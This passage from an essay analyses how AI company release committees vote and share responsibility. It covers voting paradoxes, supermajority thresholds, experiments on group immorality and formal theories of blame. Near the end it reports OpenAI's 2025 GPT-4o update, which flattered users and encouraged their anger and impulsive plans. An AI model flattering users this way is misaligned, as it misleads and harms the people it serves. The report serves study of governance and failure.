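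Another way to avoid this problem is to let one person decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. The other members then become advisers. List and Pettit suggest that company directors already have this kind of authority.

Question-by-question voting also avoids inconsistency, because it gives some questions priority over others. The committee in the first table is consistent because it accepts three conditions and the release that follows from them, but it ignores what its members think of the release itself. The remaining practical option is to require more than a simple majority and leave some questions undecided.

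### How large a majority is enough

Suppose *n* members vote on *k* conditions. If every member opposes the release, each must have voted no on at least one condition, so there are at least *n* no votes in total, an average of at least *n*/*k* per condition. At least one condition therefore received *n*/*k* or more no votes, and its share of yes votes was at most (*k* − 1)/*k*. Therefore, if every condition wins more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, at least one member must have accepted them all.

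No lower threshold works for committees of every size. If the members split into *k* equal groups, each doubting a different one of the *k* conditions, then every condition gets exactly (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, but every member opposes the release. List (2006) proves a more general version of this result in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*.

To guarantee that at least one member supports the release, each condition must pass with more than two-thirds of the votes if there are three conditions, and more than five-sixths if there are six. A committee of six could pass all six conditions 5–1 while every member opposed the release, because each member could reject a different condition. In a committee of twelve voting on six conditions, 10–2 on each would not be enough, but 11–1 would. If there are at least as many conditions as members, only a unanimous vote on each condition gives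 the guarantee. A company that adds conditions to its policy to be careful therefore also needs larger majorities.

The guarantee is only that at least one member accepts every condition. To be sure that most members do, the company needs more than (2*k* − 1)/(2*k*) of them to vote yes on each condition, or more than eleven-twelfths when there are six conditions. The no votes then add up to fewer than half the number of members, so more than half the members never vote no.

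If the committee also votes on the release itself and wants a consistent record, the release counts as one more question. In List's example, four people vote on three conditions and on whether all three hold. Each condition passes 3–1, but the group also votes 3–1 that the three do not all hold. The three-quarters majorities guaranteed that at least one person accepted every condition, but the group's record was still contradictory.

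### When different people approve each stage

A company may approve a model in stages, first for training, then for use by its own staff, then for a few customers, and finally for general release. Each group of approvers is likely to treat earlier findings as settled. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, analyse procedures in which earlier decisions bind later ones. They note that real groups often work this way because an earlier decision is legally binding, serves as a precedent or would be too hard to reverse. Such a procedure never produces a contradiction, but its result can depend on the order of the questions.

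Their example concerns a government deciding whether to act against a country that may have weapons of mass destruction. The same pattern of votes could arise in a committee deciding on a model's release. Suppose the committee votes on whether the model is dangerous, whether to restrict access to it, and whether to adopt the rule "restrict access if and only if the model is dangerous". Member A votes yes on all three. B thinks the model is harmless but wants to restrict it anyway, so she rejects the rule. C thinks the model is harmless, wants no restriction and accepts the rule.

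Whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome by deciding which question comes first. If the committee begins with the danger, it finds the model harmless 2–1, adopts the rule 2–1 and concludes that no restriction is needed. If it begins with the restriction, it votes 2–1 to restrict access, adopts the rule 2–1 and concludes that the model is dangerous, which only A believes.

B can also get the outcome she wants under the first order by voting that the model is dangerous, even though she thinks it is harmless. The committee would then restrict access, and the minutes would record that a majority judged the model dangerous when only one member believed it was. Anyone who later used the minutes to work out what each member knew would be misled.

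Large majorities give no protection when different people vote at each stage, because the proof assumes that the same people vote on every condition. For example, one panel might approve training because it trusts the planned tests, and a second might approve internal use because it considers the company's security good. A third might approve limited access because it considers the safeguards adequate, and a fourth might approve general release because it considers the monitoring ready. If everyone on the first panel thought the safeguards were too weak and everyone on the other panels distrusted the tests, all four votes could still be unanimous, even though nobody on any panel accepted the whole case for release.

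Later panels may also apply a finding more broadly than the evidence supports. One panel may judge the safeguards adequate for fifty trusted customers, and the next may read only that they are "adequate". Earlier promises can limit later choices too. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. By September it may have to cut other programmes or break a promise, even if its members never wanted those cuts. A company that has paid for training and signed up early customers may be in a similar position when it reaches the last stage.

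The people who approve general release should therefore reconsider the whole question of whether to release the model, and have the power to reopen earlier findings. This takes time, and refusing at that point wastes more money than refusing earlier. It also works only if there is enough time between stages to learn something, and OpenAI planned only a few days between Astra's stages.

### What the remedies cost

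A final vote on the whole question would have stopped the release in the first table, and it takes a few minutes. But it also blocks more good models than separate votes do, because a member who is wrongly worried about even one condition will vote no.

A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose three members each judge every condition correctly 80% of the time and err independently. A sound model meets all three conditions, and a flawed one fails exactly one. In the last two rows, each of three specialists instead judges one condition and can veto the release.

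| Rule | Sound models blocked | Flawed models released |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each condition | 28% | 8.3% |
| Majority vote on the whole | 48% | 4.5% |
| Unanimous vote on the whole | 87% | 0.2% |
| Specialist vetoes, each right 80% of the time | 49% | 12.8% |
| Specialist vetoes, each right 95% of the time | 14% | 4.5% |

Under the first rule, a majority judges any one condition of a sound model correctly 89.6% of the time, so the model passes all three about 72% of the time. In a final vote, a member supports the sound model only if she judges all three conditions correctly, which happens 51% of the time. Approval requires two such members.

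Replacing separate votes with a final vote nearly halves the number of flawed models released, but it also blocks many more sound ones. Real reviewers would do worse than these figures suggest if they had all read the same summary, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. However, a blocked model is often only delayed, since the team can address the objection and resubmit.

Requiring unanimity makes the paradox impossible, but it lets one mistaken or stubborn member hold up everyone else. List and Pettit warn that a group that needed such wide agreement would usually get nothing done. Waiting also isn't always safer. While OpenAI held Astra back, its customers were using Sol, which was easier to misuse for hacking.

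A veto for each reviewer is most useful when one person knows something the others don't. With a veto, the head of the hacking team in the invented company could have stopped the release until her team had finished its tests. The table suggests that vetoes work well if the specialists are much better judges of their own subjects than a general committee, and badly otherwise.

A veto limited to the reviewer's own subject doesn't remove the paradox, because every specialist could approve her own part while believing that a colleague's part was too weak. If reviewers may object on any ground, release again requires unanimity. A reviewer with a veto could also stall the decision. A deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit the delay, though whoever hears the appeal would then make the decision.

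OpenAI instead has one veto near the top, the SSC's power to delay a release. A single veto causes fewer delays than one for every reviewer, but it is only useful if the reviewers' doubts reach the committee.

The best compromise for most committees is probably a final vote in which each member who votes no must say which condition she doubts. Otherwise, the record in the first example would show three satisfied conditions and a unanimous vote against release, and the engineers would not know what to fix.

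### Companies where one executive decides

The paradox can arise only in a group that votes on separate conditions and derives its decision from the results. OpenAI's SAG does not have to decide this way. A single person with consistent opinions can't produce the paradox.

A chief executive can still run into this problem through the reports she receives. Suppose she gets three reports, each giving the majority view of the same group of reviewers: the tests are trustworthy, the safeguards are strong enough, and the monitoring is ready. She would naturally assume that most of the reviewers favour release, but all of them might oppose it.

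OpenAI has some protection against this because its SAG has to consider whether the model as a whole is "safe enough to deploy". It loses that protection if the chair assembles the recommendation from separate findings. Google DeepMind's councils would be more exposed, because they make the decision themselves and a safety case has many parts. A council could approve a release that none of its members wants if it votes on the case part by part, but not if it votes once on the entire case.

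A chief executive who relies on reports can find out by asking each reviewer whether he or she would release the model.

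## Whether people accept more harm when they decide in groups

A reviewer's answer to that question may depend on how many other people are deciding. In the voting paradox, the members' opinions stay the same, and the method of counting alone produces a result that none of them wants. But deciding in a group might also change people's choices, so that someone who would refuse to release a model on her own authority votes for it as one of nine. Economists and psychologists have tested this in experiments with dice, money and mice. They often find such a change, but the largest tests of ordinary majority voting, which many boards use, do not.

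### How little one vote can count

A vote is pivotal if changing it alone would change the result. On a nine-member board that decides by simple majority, a director's vote is pivotal only when the other eight split four to four. If each of the eight approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a split is 70*p*⁴(1 − *p*)⁴, because there are 70 ways to pick the four who approve. The table gives the chance of casting a pivotal vote on boards of three sizes.

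| Chance that each other member approves | Three members | Five members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 27% |
| 80% | 32% | 15% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 18% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

Suppose a director would feel 100 units of guilt if her vote decided the approval of a harmful model, and none if it didn't. If she approves the model alone, she feels all 100. On a board of nine, her expected guilt from voting yes is 27 units if each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no, and fewer than five if each of them approves with probability 0.8. Now suppose that voting yes earns her the chief executive's goodwill, which she values at 10 units. The goodwill outweighs her expected guilt only in the last case, when she expects the motion to pass anyway.

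This arithmetic applies only if she would feel no guilt unless her vote made the difference. Under the amended causal test that Thompson adopts, she would be a cause of the harm whenever the motion passed with her support, so she may be deceiving herself about her responsibility. A small chance of deciding the vote is also a poor excuse when the harm is very large. If a release would kill 1,000 people, a 4.6% chance still amounts to 46 expected deaths.

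Her estimate also depends on how well she knows her colleagues. If she has no idea how they lean, so that every value of *p* seems equally likely, the chance that her vote is pivotal is one in nine. A director who explains what worries her may also change several other votes.

#### When the discount matters

A smaller chance of being pivotal reduces the guilt a voter can expect from a harmful vote, but it can also reduce the expected reward, so the vote is not always more tempting. Let *q* be the chance that her vote is pivotal, *G* her guilt if she causes the harm, and *B* her gain if the release goes ahead. Let *v* be whatever she gets from the act of voting yes, even if the motion fails. Voting yes is worth *v* + *qB* − *qG* more to her than voting no, so she votes yes when *G* is less than *B* + *v*/*q*.

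If *v* is zero, *q* has no effect, and she votes as she would decide alone. If *v* is positive, as with the chief executive's goodwill, a small *q* makes *v* count for much more. If *v* is negative, perhaps because she takes pride in voting on principle, a small *q* makes her more cautious than she would be alone. Much of the disagreement among the experiments comes from whether participants were paid for how they voted or for the result.

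### Ten euros or a mouse

The starkest experiment paid people for their own choice, whatever the group did. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Everyone first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. (Laboratories had bred the mice for research, found them unsuitable and would normally have killed them all, which participants learned only afterwards.)

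Of these people, 124 decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who chose the money received it, but if even one member of a group chose it, all eight of the group's mice died.

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. This rise of about 13 percentage points suggests that groups changed people's choices, though it is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Every mouse in all 16 groups died, but this mostly reflects the rule that a group's mice survived only if all eight members refused the money. If everyone had behaved exactly as people did alone, the chance of that in any one group would still have been under 1%.

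Participants also estimated the chance that all seven others had refused, the only case in which their own refusal would save the mice. The lower their estimate, the more likely they were to take the money. This fits the formula, since anyone who chose the €10 received it whatever the others did. From these answers, Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice if the decision had been theirs alone. Nobody faced that choice, so the figure depends on their model of guilt. About 18% of those who were certain that the mice would die anyway still turned down the money.

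The result held when the same team replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% took €10 for themselves instead, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight. The researchers then ran an unannounced second round. People deciding alone behaved almost exactly as before, but the share taking the money in groups rose by 12.5 percentage points. Most participants had greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome, and they adjusted once they learned that someone in their group had already destroyed the donation. The second-round result is more worrying for boards because they make similar decisions repeatedly.

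In another version, members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. In the first round, 43.3% of those who chose first took the money, about the same as people deciding alone. In the second round, 76.7% did. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, nearly everyone after them took the money too.

However, one selfish person was enough to cause the harm in these groups, and a member who refused gave up €10 without saving anything unless the other seven also refused. Few companies would let any one of eight committee members release a model. The experiment looks more like an industry in which any of eight companies could sell a dangerous ability and each knows that its own restraint might achieve nothing. Anthropic specifically allows for that argument in its rules on marginal risk.

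### When everyone has to agree

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested the opposite rule, under which either of two people could prevent the selfish result. In their basic game, a participant chose either $5 each for herself and a stranger or $6 for herself and $1 for the stranger. According to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, about 74% gave up the extra dollar. The researchers then had two people decide about one stranger, who received $1 only if both chose selfishly. The share choosing selfishly rose from 26% to 65%, according to Regner in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*.

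Each person in a pair could guarantee the stranger $5, so neither could claim to be powerless. But each could also choose selfishly and rely on the other to be fair. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the same opportunity if both must approve a release. Either might approve a doubtful case, assuming the other would stop it if it were really dangerous.

Regner repeated the comparison with far fewer people. In the first round, 5 of 15 chose selfishly alone and 12 of 20 did in pairs. When the stranger had first had to decide whether to trust them, 1 of 16 chose selfishly alone and 9 of 20 did in pairs. The samples are small, but selfish choices were more common in pairs both times.

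Some of this may have an innocent explanation, since a member of a pair who chooses selfishly may also be trying to earn an extra dollar for her partner. *Moral Transgressions by Groups* (Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser, 2020) raises this objection, among others, and reports a much larger experiment designed to separate the possible motives. In it, 4,680 online participants in groups of three voted on whether to take $1.50 meant for a charity for seriously ill children and split it among themselves. Taking the money required one yes vote in some groups, two in others, and all three in the rest.

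When members voted at the same time, 67% voted to take the money if one vote was enough, 73% if it took two and 79% if it took three. But people who wanted the money had less reason to vote for it when few votes were needed, because they could leave that to others. The researchers therefore asked some members how they would vote for every possible combination of the other members' votes, and counted only the answers for cases where the member's own vote would have decided the outcome.

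When a member's vote alone was enough, 49% took the money. The share rose to 63% when members had the deciding second vote after one colleague had said yes, and to 78% when they had the deciding third vote after two colleagues had said yes. These members knew that the result depended on them, so a small chance of being pivotal can't explain why they were more willing when colleagues had already agreed.

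Feess and colleagues then replaced the other two members' votes with random draws. The decisive member still cast the deciding vote, but no longer shared the decision with anyone. Under the rule that required all three votes, the share taking the money fell from 78% to 67%, which suggests that sharing guilt with real people had been part of the reason members took it.

Reluctance to disappoint others in the group also influenced decisions. Members were more likely to take the money when others in their group wanted it, even when the others' votes had no effect. One participant who refused the money still worried that "the people in my group will probably be upset with me". Members of a release committee may feel this reluctance more strongly, because they have to keep working with their colleagues, often for years.

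Requiring unanimity still protected the charity best, even though it made each member more willing to vote yes. Given how often members voted yes in the simultaneous votes, a group would take the charity's money about 96% of the time if one vote were enough, 82% of the time if it took two, and 49% of the time if it took all three.

### Majority votes that made nobody more selfish

The main evidence against the claim comes from Sweden, where Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (*Voting and (im)moral behavior*, 2022) ran three experiments with 1,983 people and found no sign that voting made them more selfish.

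In the first, 574 students chose between 63 Swedish kronor (about $7.50) and a donation of the same amount, which would buy 20 doses of measles vaccine. Some decided alone, and others voted in groups of 49, with the majority's choice applying to everyone in the group. Of those deciding alone, 21.1% took the money, compared with 21.4% of the voters. At those rates, the chance that any one vote would decide the outcome was roughly one in 100,000, so if dilution always made people selfish, the voters should have been clearly more likely to take the money.

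The second experiment used groups of five, about the size of many committees. Each group held 150 tokens intended for a charity. Participants either decided individually whether to take 30 tokens or voted on whether all five members should take 30 each. Across four charities, people deciding alone took the tokens 51% of the time, and voters chose to take them 44% of the time. Men accounted for the whole difference. Unlike in Bonn, people who thought their vote was unlikely to matter were no more selfish than the rest.

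In the third experiment, each of the five people proposed an amount, and the middle proposal applied to them all. This procedure made no detectable difference to how much people tried to take.

Differences in how the experiments paid people probably explain most of the conflict with the mouse study. In Bonn, the reward came with the individual's choice, so a smaller chance of being pivotal reduced only the guilt. In Sweden, a selfish vote paid nothing unless the majority agreed (*v* is zero in the formula), so a smaller chance of being pivotal reduced both the expected reward and the guilt. A voter who tipped the result in a group of five would also take five times as much from the charity as someone deciding alone, which may be why the second experiment found voters a little kinder.

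The American experiment also paid people for the result, and they did become more willing to accept harm when they decided with others. One difference is that its decisive members knew how their colleagues had voted, while the Swedish voters did not. When the Americans voted without knowing this, the difference between needing one vote and needing two was too small to rule out chance. A committee is therefore probably safer if its members write down their votes before anyone speaks than if they vote aloud in turn.

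In a 2026 study by some of the same Swedish researchers, Nautilus reports, people could either split money equally with a stranger or let the stranger have more, which cost them nothing and in one version of the game earned them slightly more. Among people deciding alone, 57% withheld the extra money, compared with 68% of those voting in a group. Voters were more spiteful than people deciding alone, but no more selfish. The researchers' explanation, in AlphaGalileo's *Envy influences the way we vote*, is that destructive emotions more easily influence a vote that is unlikely to be decisive. In the formula, spite is a reward from the act of voting, and such rewards matter more when a vote is less likely to be decisive. Resentment of a rival company, or of colleagues who keep raising objections, could affect a release vote in the same way.

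### What discussion adds

Committee members also talk to each other, and *I Lie?* (Kocher, Schudy and Spantig, 2016), a working paper published in *Management Science* in 2018, tested how talking affects honesty. The 273 participants watched a video of a die roll and reported the number. They were paid more for higher numbers but nothing for a six, so a liar would report a five.

Everyone first did this alone. Some then joined groups of three and chatted online for up to five minutes before each privately entered a number. In some groups, members earned money only if all three entered the same number. In the rest, each member's pay depended only on their own entry.

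The groups lied much more than individuals did, and about equally under both pay schemes. When pay depended only on a member's own entry, each member alone decided whether to lie, and the experimenters could see each lie. So neither diluted responsibility nor the hope of going unnoticed in a group can explain the increase. In the chats, members gave more arguments for lying than for honesty, and hearing these arguments seems to have changed what they regarded as normal. After the chat, participants gave higher estimates of how many people in an earlier experiment had lied. The number of members who had lied when alone had only a small effect on what the group did.

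Some of the effect may have lasted after people left their groups. When everyone decided alone again, 82% to 85% of former group members lied, compared with 72% of people who had never been in a group, though that difference could be due to chance.

These lies cost only the experimenters money. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib et al., 2021) combined data from experiments with about 11,000 participants in total and found that people who could profit by lying together did so less when the lie hurt a third party. That is some reason to expect a committee to behave better when it is thinking about hospital patients.

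#### Risky and cautious shifts

Older research seemed to show that groups took more risks than individuals. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, asked management students to advise fictional people facing risky choices, such as whether to leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. Each student stated the lowest odds of success at which he would recommend the risk, and then the students agreed on a joint answer in groups. The groups generally accepted worse odds than their members had accepted alone. Psychologists called this the "risky shift".

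Other experimenters soon found questions on which discussion made groups more cautious. One, from the set Stoner had used, asked whether an engaged couple who had discovered sharp disagreements should still marry. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that discussion also shifted opinions unrelated to risk. French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and students who already had a poor opinion of Americans thought worse of them. Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean, an effect now called group polarisation.

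If discussion strengthens members' initial leanings in release decisions too, who sits on the committee matters more than whether a committee decides. Five product managers who mildly favour a launch may come to favour it strongly, while five safety researchers with mild doubts may become firmly opposed, which could also be a mistake.

Groups can also think more clearly than individuals. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews experiments in which groups made fewer reasoning errors than individuals and made choices that better served their own material interests. A board might therefore catch a flawed test result that a single executive would miss. It might also see more clearly how much a delay would cost.

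### Facts and doubts that nobody mentions

A committee can accept too much danger because its members never combine what they know, even if none of them has become less scrupulous. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best when all the facts were known. In some groups every member read all the facts, while in others each member read about only some of the best candidate's strengths, though the four together had read about all of them.

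More than four-fifths of the fully informed groups chose the best candidate, but only about a fifth of the others did. Members talked mostly about what they all already knew, and they tended to mention facts that supported their initial preferences. Later studies have repeatedly confirmed this. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 of them and found that groups whose members each held different facts were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the facts.

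Only the chair had read page 19 of the hacking team's report, so its contents are information of this kind. The students failed to share what they knew even though they had no reason to withhold it. A real committee could do worse, because a chair who wants the launch to succeed has a reason to stay silent.

People also keep doubts to themselves. James Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors (board members who are not executives of the company) at medium-sized American companies. In *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards*, they found that directors who were worried about the company's strategy tended to underestimate how many colleagues shared their concern. Those who thought they were alone said less in meetings, and poorly performing companies with such boards were more likely to keep their strategy.

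A survey like this can't establish cause as firmly as an experiment, and it concerned strategies that lost money, not products that hurt outsiders. But it is about real directors, so it is more relevant to boards than any of the experiments with students.

The same mistake can also make a director think her vote counts for less than it does. Suppose the other eight members of a nine-member board are each as likely to refuse as to approve, but she believes each has an 80% chance of approving. She would put her chance of being pivotal at under 5% when it is 27%. The participants in Bonn instead overestimated how much their votes mattered, but they had never met, so none of them had sat through meetings in which everyone else appeared content.

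Asking members to submit their doubts in writing before a meeting would help with both problems. The chair could still leave a colleague's doubt off the agenda, but only deliberately.

### From students to executives

The experiments on harm, selfishness and lying used students and online volunteers, who decided anonymously and for small sums. Participants in the American voting experiment earned $1.14 on average. Executives, by contrast, know their colleagues, deal with technical evidence, and may have to defend a decision for years.

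The biggest difference between the mouse experiment and a decision to release an AI model is that everyone in the experiment knew exactly what would happen. An AI model might cause a disaster but probably won't, and it may help a great many people. A committee member who votes to release it usually thinks this is the right decision. The experiments show what people do when they know which option is selfish and have an excuse for choosing it. They are much less informative about honest disagreement over risk. The research on discussion and unshared facts is more relevant to that.

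Large shareholdings also complicate the comparison. Suppose a director owns shares worth $50 million and expects a release to raise their price by 2%. She gains $1 million if the release goes ahead, however she votes. If her vote has a 4.6% chance of deciding the outcome, voting yes gains her $46,000 on average. Her expected guilt shrinks in the same proportion. The shares therefore give her a strong reason to favour release, but no stronger on a board of nine than if she were deciding alone. They may also make her careful, since a disaster would lower the share price.

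Rewards for voting a certain way are more dangerous in a group. If a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group expects to lose her reappointment for opposing a launch, she risks her position even when her opposition doesn't change the decision. A manager who doesn't want to be the person who spoiled a colleague's launch has a similar reason to go along. Companies might reduce the temptation to approve risky launches more by protecting dissenters' jobs than by limiting how many shares their committee members own. A secret ballot would also protect dissenters, but it would make it harder for outsiders to hold individual members accountable.

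Unlike the students, executives also risk colleagues, courts or journalists finding out how they voted. If a director fears blame for having supported a harmful release, even when her vote wasn't needed, the fear works like a negative *v* and makes her more cautious. Whether it outweighs the chief executive's goodwill probably varies a lot between companies.

A moderate change in how individuals vote could still greatly change how often the group approves a risky release. If each of nine members approves one 46% of the time, a majority approves it about 40% of the time. If the group setting raises each member's rate to 58.6%, the increase seen with the mice, the majority's rate rises to about 70%. The Swedish results give reason to doubt that majority voting alone would produce such an increase, but pressure from colleagues or a one-sided discussion might.

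### Doubts inside AI companies

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, despite its testers' doubts. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether those impressions were enough to stop the launch despite the good results. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

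The testers did speak up, and whoever made the decision knew of their doubts, so this was not a case of people wrongly believing that nobody shared their concerns. The case somewhat resembles the experiment with the student candidates. OpenAI had been discussing the danger of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-launch test for it. The people trying the model noticed something odd about its tone but did not label it sycophancy. If someone had connected the odd tone to sycophancy, the warning would have been harder to dismiss.

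In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether a committee voted, who made the final decision, or whether anyone involved would have decided differently alone. One executive looking at the same favourable figures might easily have made the same mistake. The case shows more clearly that people tend to give a precise measurement more weight than a vague doubt, whether they decide alone or in a group. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

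The other case concerns unreleased models. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to continue training new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

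Two dozen sources are enough to establish that serious doubts exist, but not what share of the staff holds them. The people who talk to journalists may also be more worried than their colleagues. Employees who doubt a model may not be on the committee that will judge it, or be able to influence its members.

So far the companies have held these models back, which is the opposite of what one would expect if their committees were dismissing danger. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Anthropic also warned that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

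The Axios story may also have made it harder for doubters to believe they are alone. The directors Westphal and Bednar studied stayed quiet partly because each misjudged what the others thought. Anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI who has read the story knows that many colleagues share such doubts, so a committee member who later approves one of these models will find it hard to say she kept quiet because she thought nobody else was worried.

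## How much responsibility each member bears

Even a member who spoke freely and knew the risks can still offer the excuse that her vote made no difference. If a board of nine unanimously approves a harmful release, each director can truthfully say that the board would have approved it without her vote. Whether that excuses her depends on what makes a person responsible for something many people did together.

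### How close a vote came to deciding the result

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose a measure called the degree of responsibility. A member who voted for the winning side scores 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the fewest other votes that would have to change before hers became pivotal. If a nine-member board approves a release 5–4, any approver could have stopped it by switching, so *k* is 0 and each of the five scores 1. If the vote is 9–0, four others would have to switch before any one member's vote became pivotal, so each scores 1/5. Anyone who votes against an approved release scores 0.

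| Vote | Other votes that would have to change | Each approver's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6–3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 7–2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 8–1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 9–0 | 4 | 1/5 |

These scores add up to 5 when the vote is 5–4 and to 1.8 when it is 9–0, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they don't behave like probabilities either, although they lie between 0 and 1.

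Unanimity lowers each member's score because the formula measures how many votes the majority could have lost and still won. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the same number to check whether a system would keep working if parts of it failed, since a part with a low score has backups. Similarly, a 9–0 approval would have passed even if any four directors had voted no. But each director acted just as she would have in a 5–4 majority, voting yes on the same evidence.

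Chockler and Halpern's formula would also reward the wrong conduct if it were used to measure guilt. After a provisional 5–4 vote for release, an approver could halve her own score by persuading one of the four dissenters to approve. Chockler and Halpern don't claim to measure guilt. They deliberately leave out what people intended and what else they could have done, and they accept that a moral judgement needs both.

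Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to bear given what she believes before she acts. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but none of them knows who has which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

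The same calculation works for a vote. If a director expects each of her eight colleagues to approve with probability 0.8, her degree of blame for the approval is about 0.33. Her chance of casting the deciding vote is only 4.6%, but the formula also counts, at a discount, cases in which the motion passes with votes to spare. She therefore has much less of an excuse than the 4.6% suggests.

In the invented company, the chair has a higher degree of blame than his colleagues. The committee voted 4–1, so each member who approved has a degree of responsibility of one-half for the recommendation. Suppose they all expected that vote and expected the chief executive to follow the recommendation. If the chair had read page 19 and put the chance of a disaster at 10%, his degree of blame for it is 0.05. A colleague who had read only the summary and put the chance at 1% has a degree of blame of 0.005.

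The colleague may bear more blame than that, because negligent ignorance is no excuse. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that he didn't know was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 given what he believed, but high if he should have known of the danger and checked. Similarly, if the committee members ought to have read the full report, which the formula can't determine, their blame rises to 0.05 as well.

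### Why every approver counts as a cause

Braham and van Hees use an all-or-nothing test of causation, of which Thompson's amended test is a version. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act. In a 9–0 vote, any five approvals are enough for release and four are not. Every director belongs to at least one group of five, so every director is a cause of the release. Chockler and Halpern would agree, because their score is above 0 for every cause. On both accounts, a director is wrong to say that her vote contributed nothing, but neither account settles whether the surplus votes make her less guilty.

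Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she was a cause of it, made her own choice, and had a reasonable alternative that would have made her less likely to be a cause. The alternative need not have prevented the outcome. If two snipers shoot the same victim, and the first knew that the second would fire in any case, the first is still responsible because he could have chosen not to shoot. A director who votes to approve a release, certain that her eight colleagues will do the same, can likewise be responsible because she could have voted no.

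A committee member is responsible for supporting a risky release only if she had an alternative that others could fairly demand she take. A driver who gives his car to an armed hijacker is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows, because he might have been killed for refusing. A committee member who risks only her reappointment by opposing the release has a much weaker claim to have had no choice.

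Braham and van Hees don't assign amounts of moral responsibility, but in *Degrees of Causation* (2009) they use the test to measure each person's causal contribution.

The test can yield too many causes. If a man promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies, his failure to water it is a cause under the test, but so is the Queen of England's. Braham and van Hees reply that whoever applies the test must first decide whose conduct is in question and justify that choice.

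They also concede that the test can go wrong when people have conditional plans. Suppose one assassin poisons a victim, and a second, who would otherwise have shot the victim, sees the signs of poison and does nothing. When applied to the assassins' plans, the test counts the second assassin as a cause of the death. It would treat a deputy who was ready to approve a release in the chief executive's absence the same way. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) calls their account the most influential formal one, but objects to its causal condition and to its use of game theory instead of causal models.

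### Whether taking part is enough

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people can be accountable for what a group does even if their own contribution made no difference. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, about 1,000 planes with 8,000 crewmen took part, and the raid probably killed 35,000 civilians in one night. Since 999 planes would have killed just as many, each crewman could say he had made no difference. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), Kutz still holds all of them accountable, because each intended to do his part in the raid.

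Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extends complicity to everyone who knowingly takes part in a collective wrong, whether or not they contribute causally. That would clearly include an engineer who dislikes a release but prepares the launch because it is her job. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers another basis for complicity, which is that a person's professional role depends on the organisation's principles. On that view, a safety reviewer might be complicit partly because of her job.

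If Kutz is right, "my vote made no difference" is no excuse. But he calls intentional participation a "threshold condition" for accountability. A pilot, a planner and a mechanic may all meet that condition, and meeting it doesn't show how much each of them is to blame. Some philosophers also doubt that anyone can take part in a wrong without causally contributing to it.

### Advisers, executives, directors, abstainers and dissenters

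The table applies the three approaches to people who might be involved in a harmful release. When the board itself votes, a motion passes only with a majority of the votes cast, so a tie defeats it.

| Person | Degree of responsibility | Necessary part of a sufficient set? | Knowingly took part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser whose support the chief executive needed | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser whose opposition the chief executive would have ignored | 0 | No | Yes |
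| Chief executive who approved | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| One of nine directors who knew and did nothing, when five could have reversed the decision | 1/5 | Yes | Arguably |
| Director who abstained when the board approved 4–3 with two abstentions | 1 | Yes | Depends on her reason |
| Director who voted no and lost 5–4 | 0 | No | Depends on what she does next |

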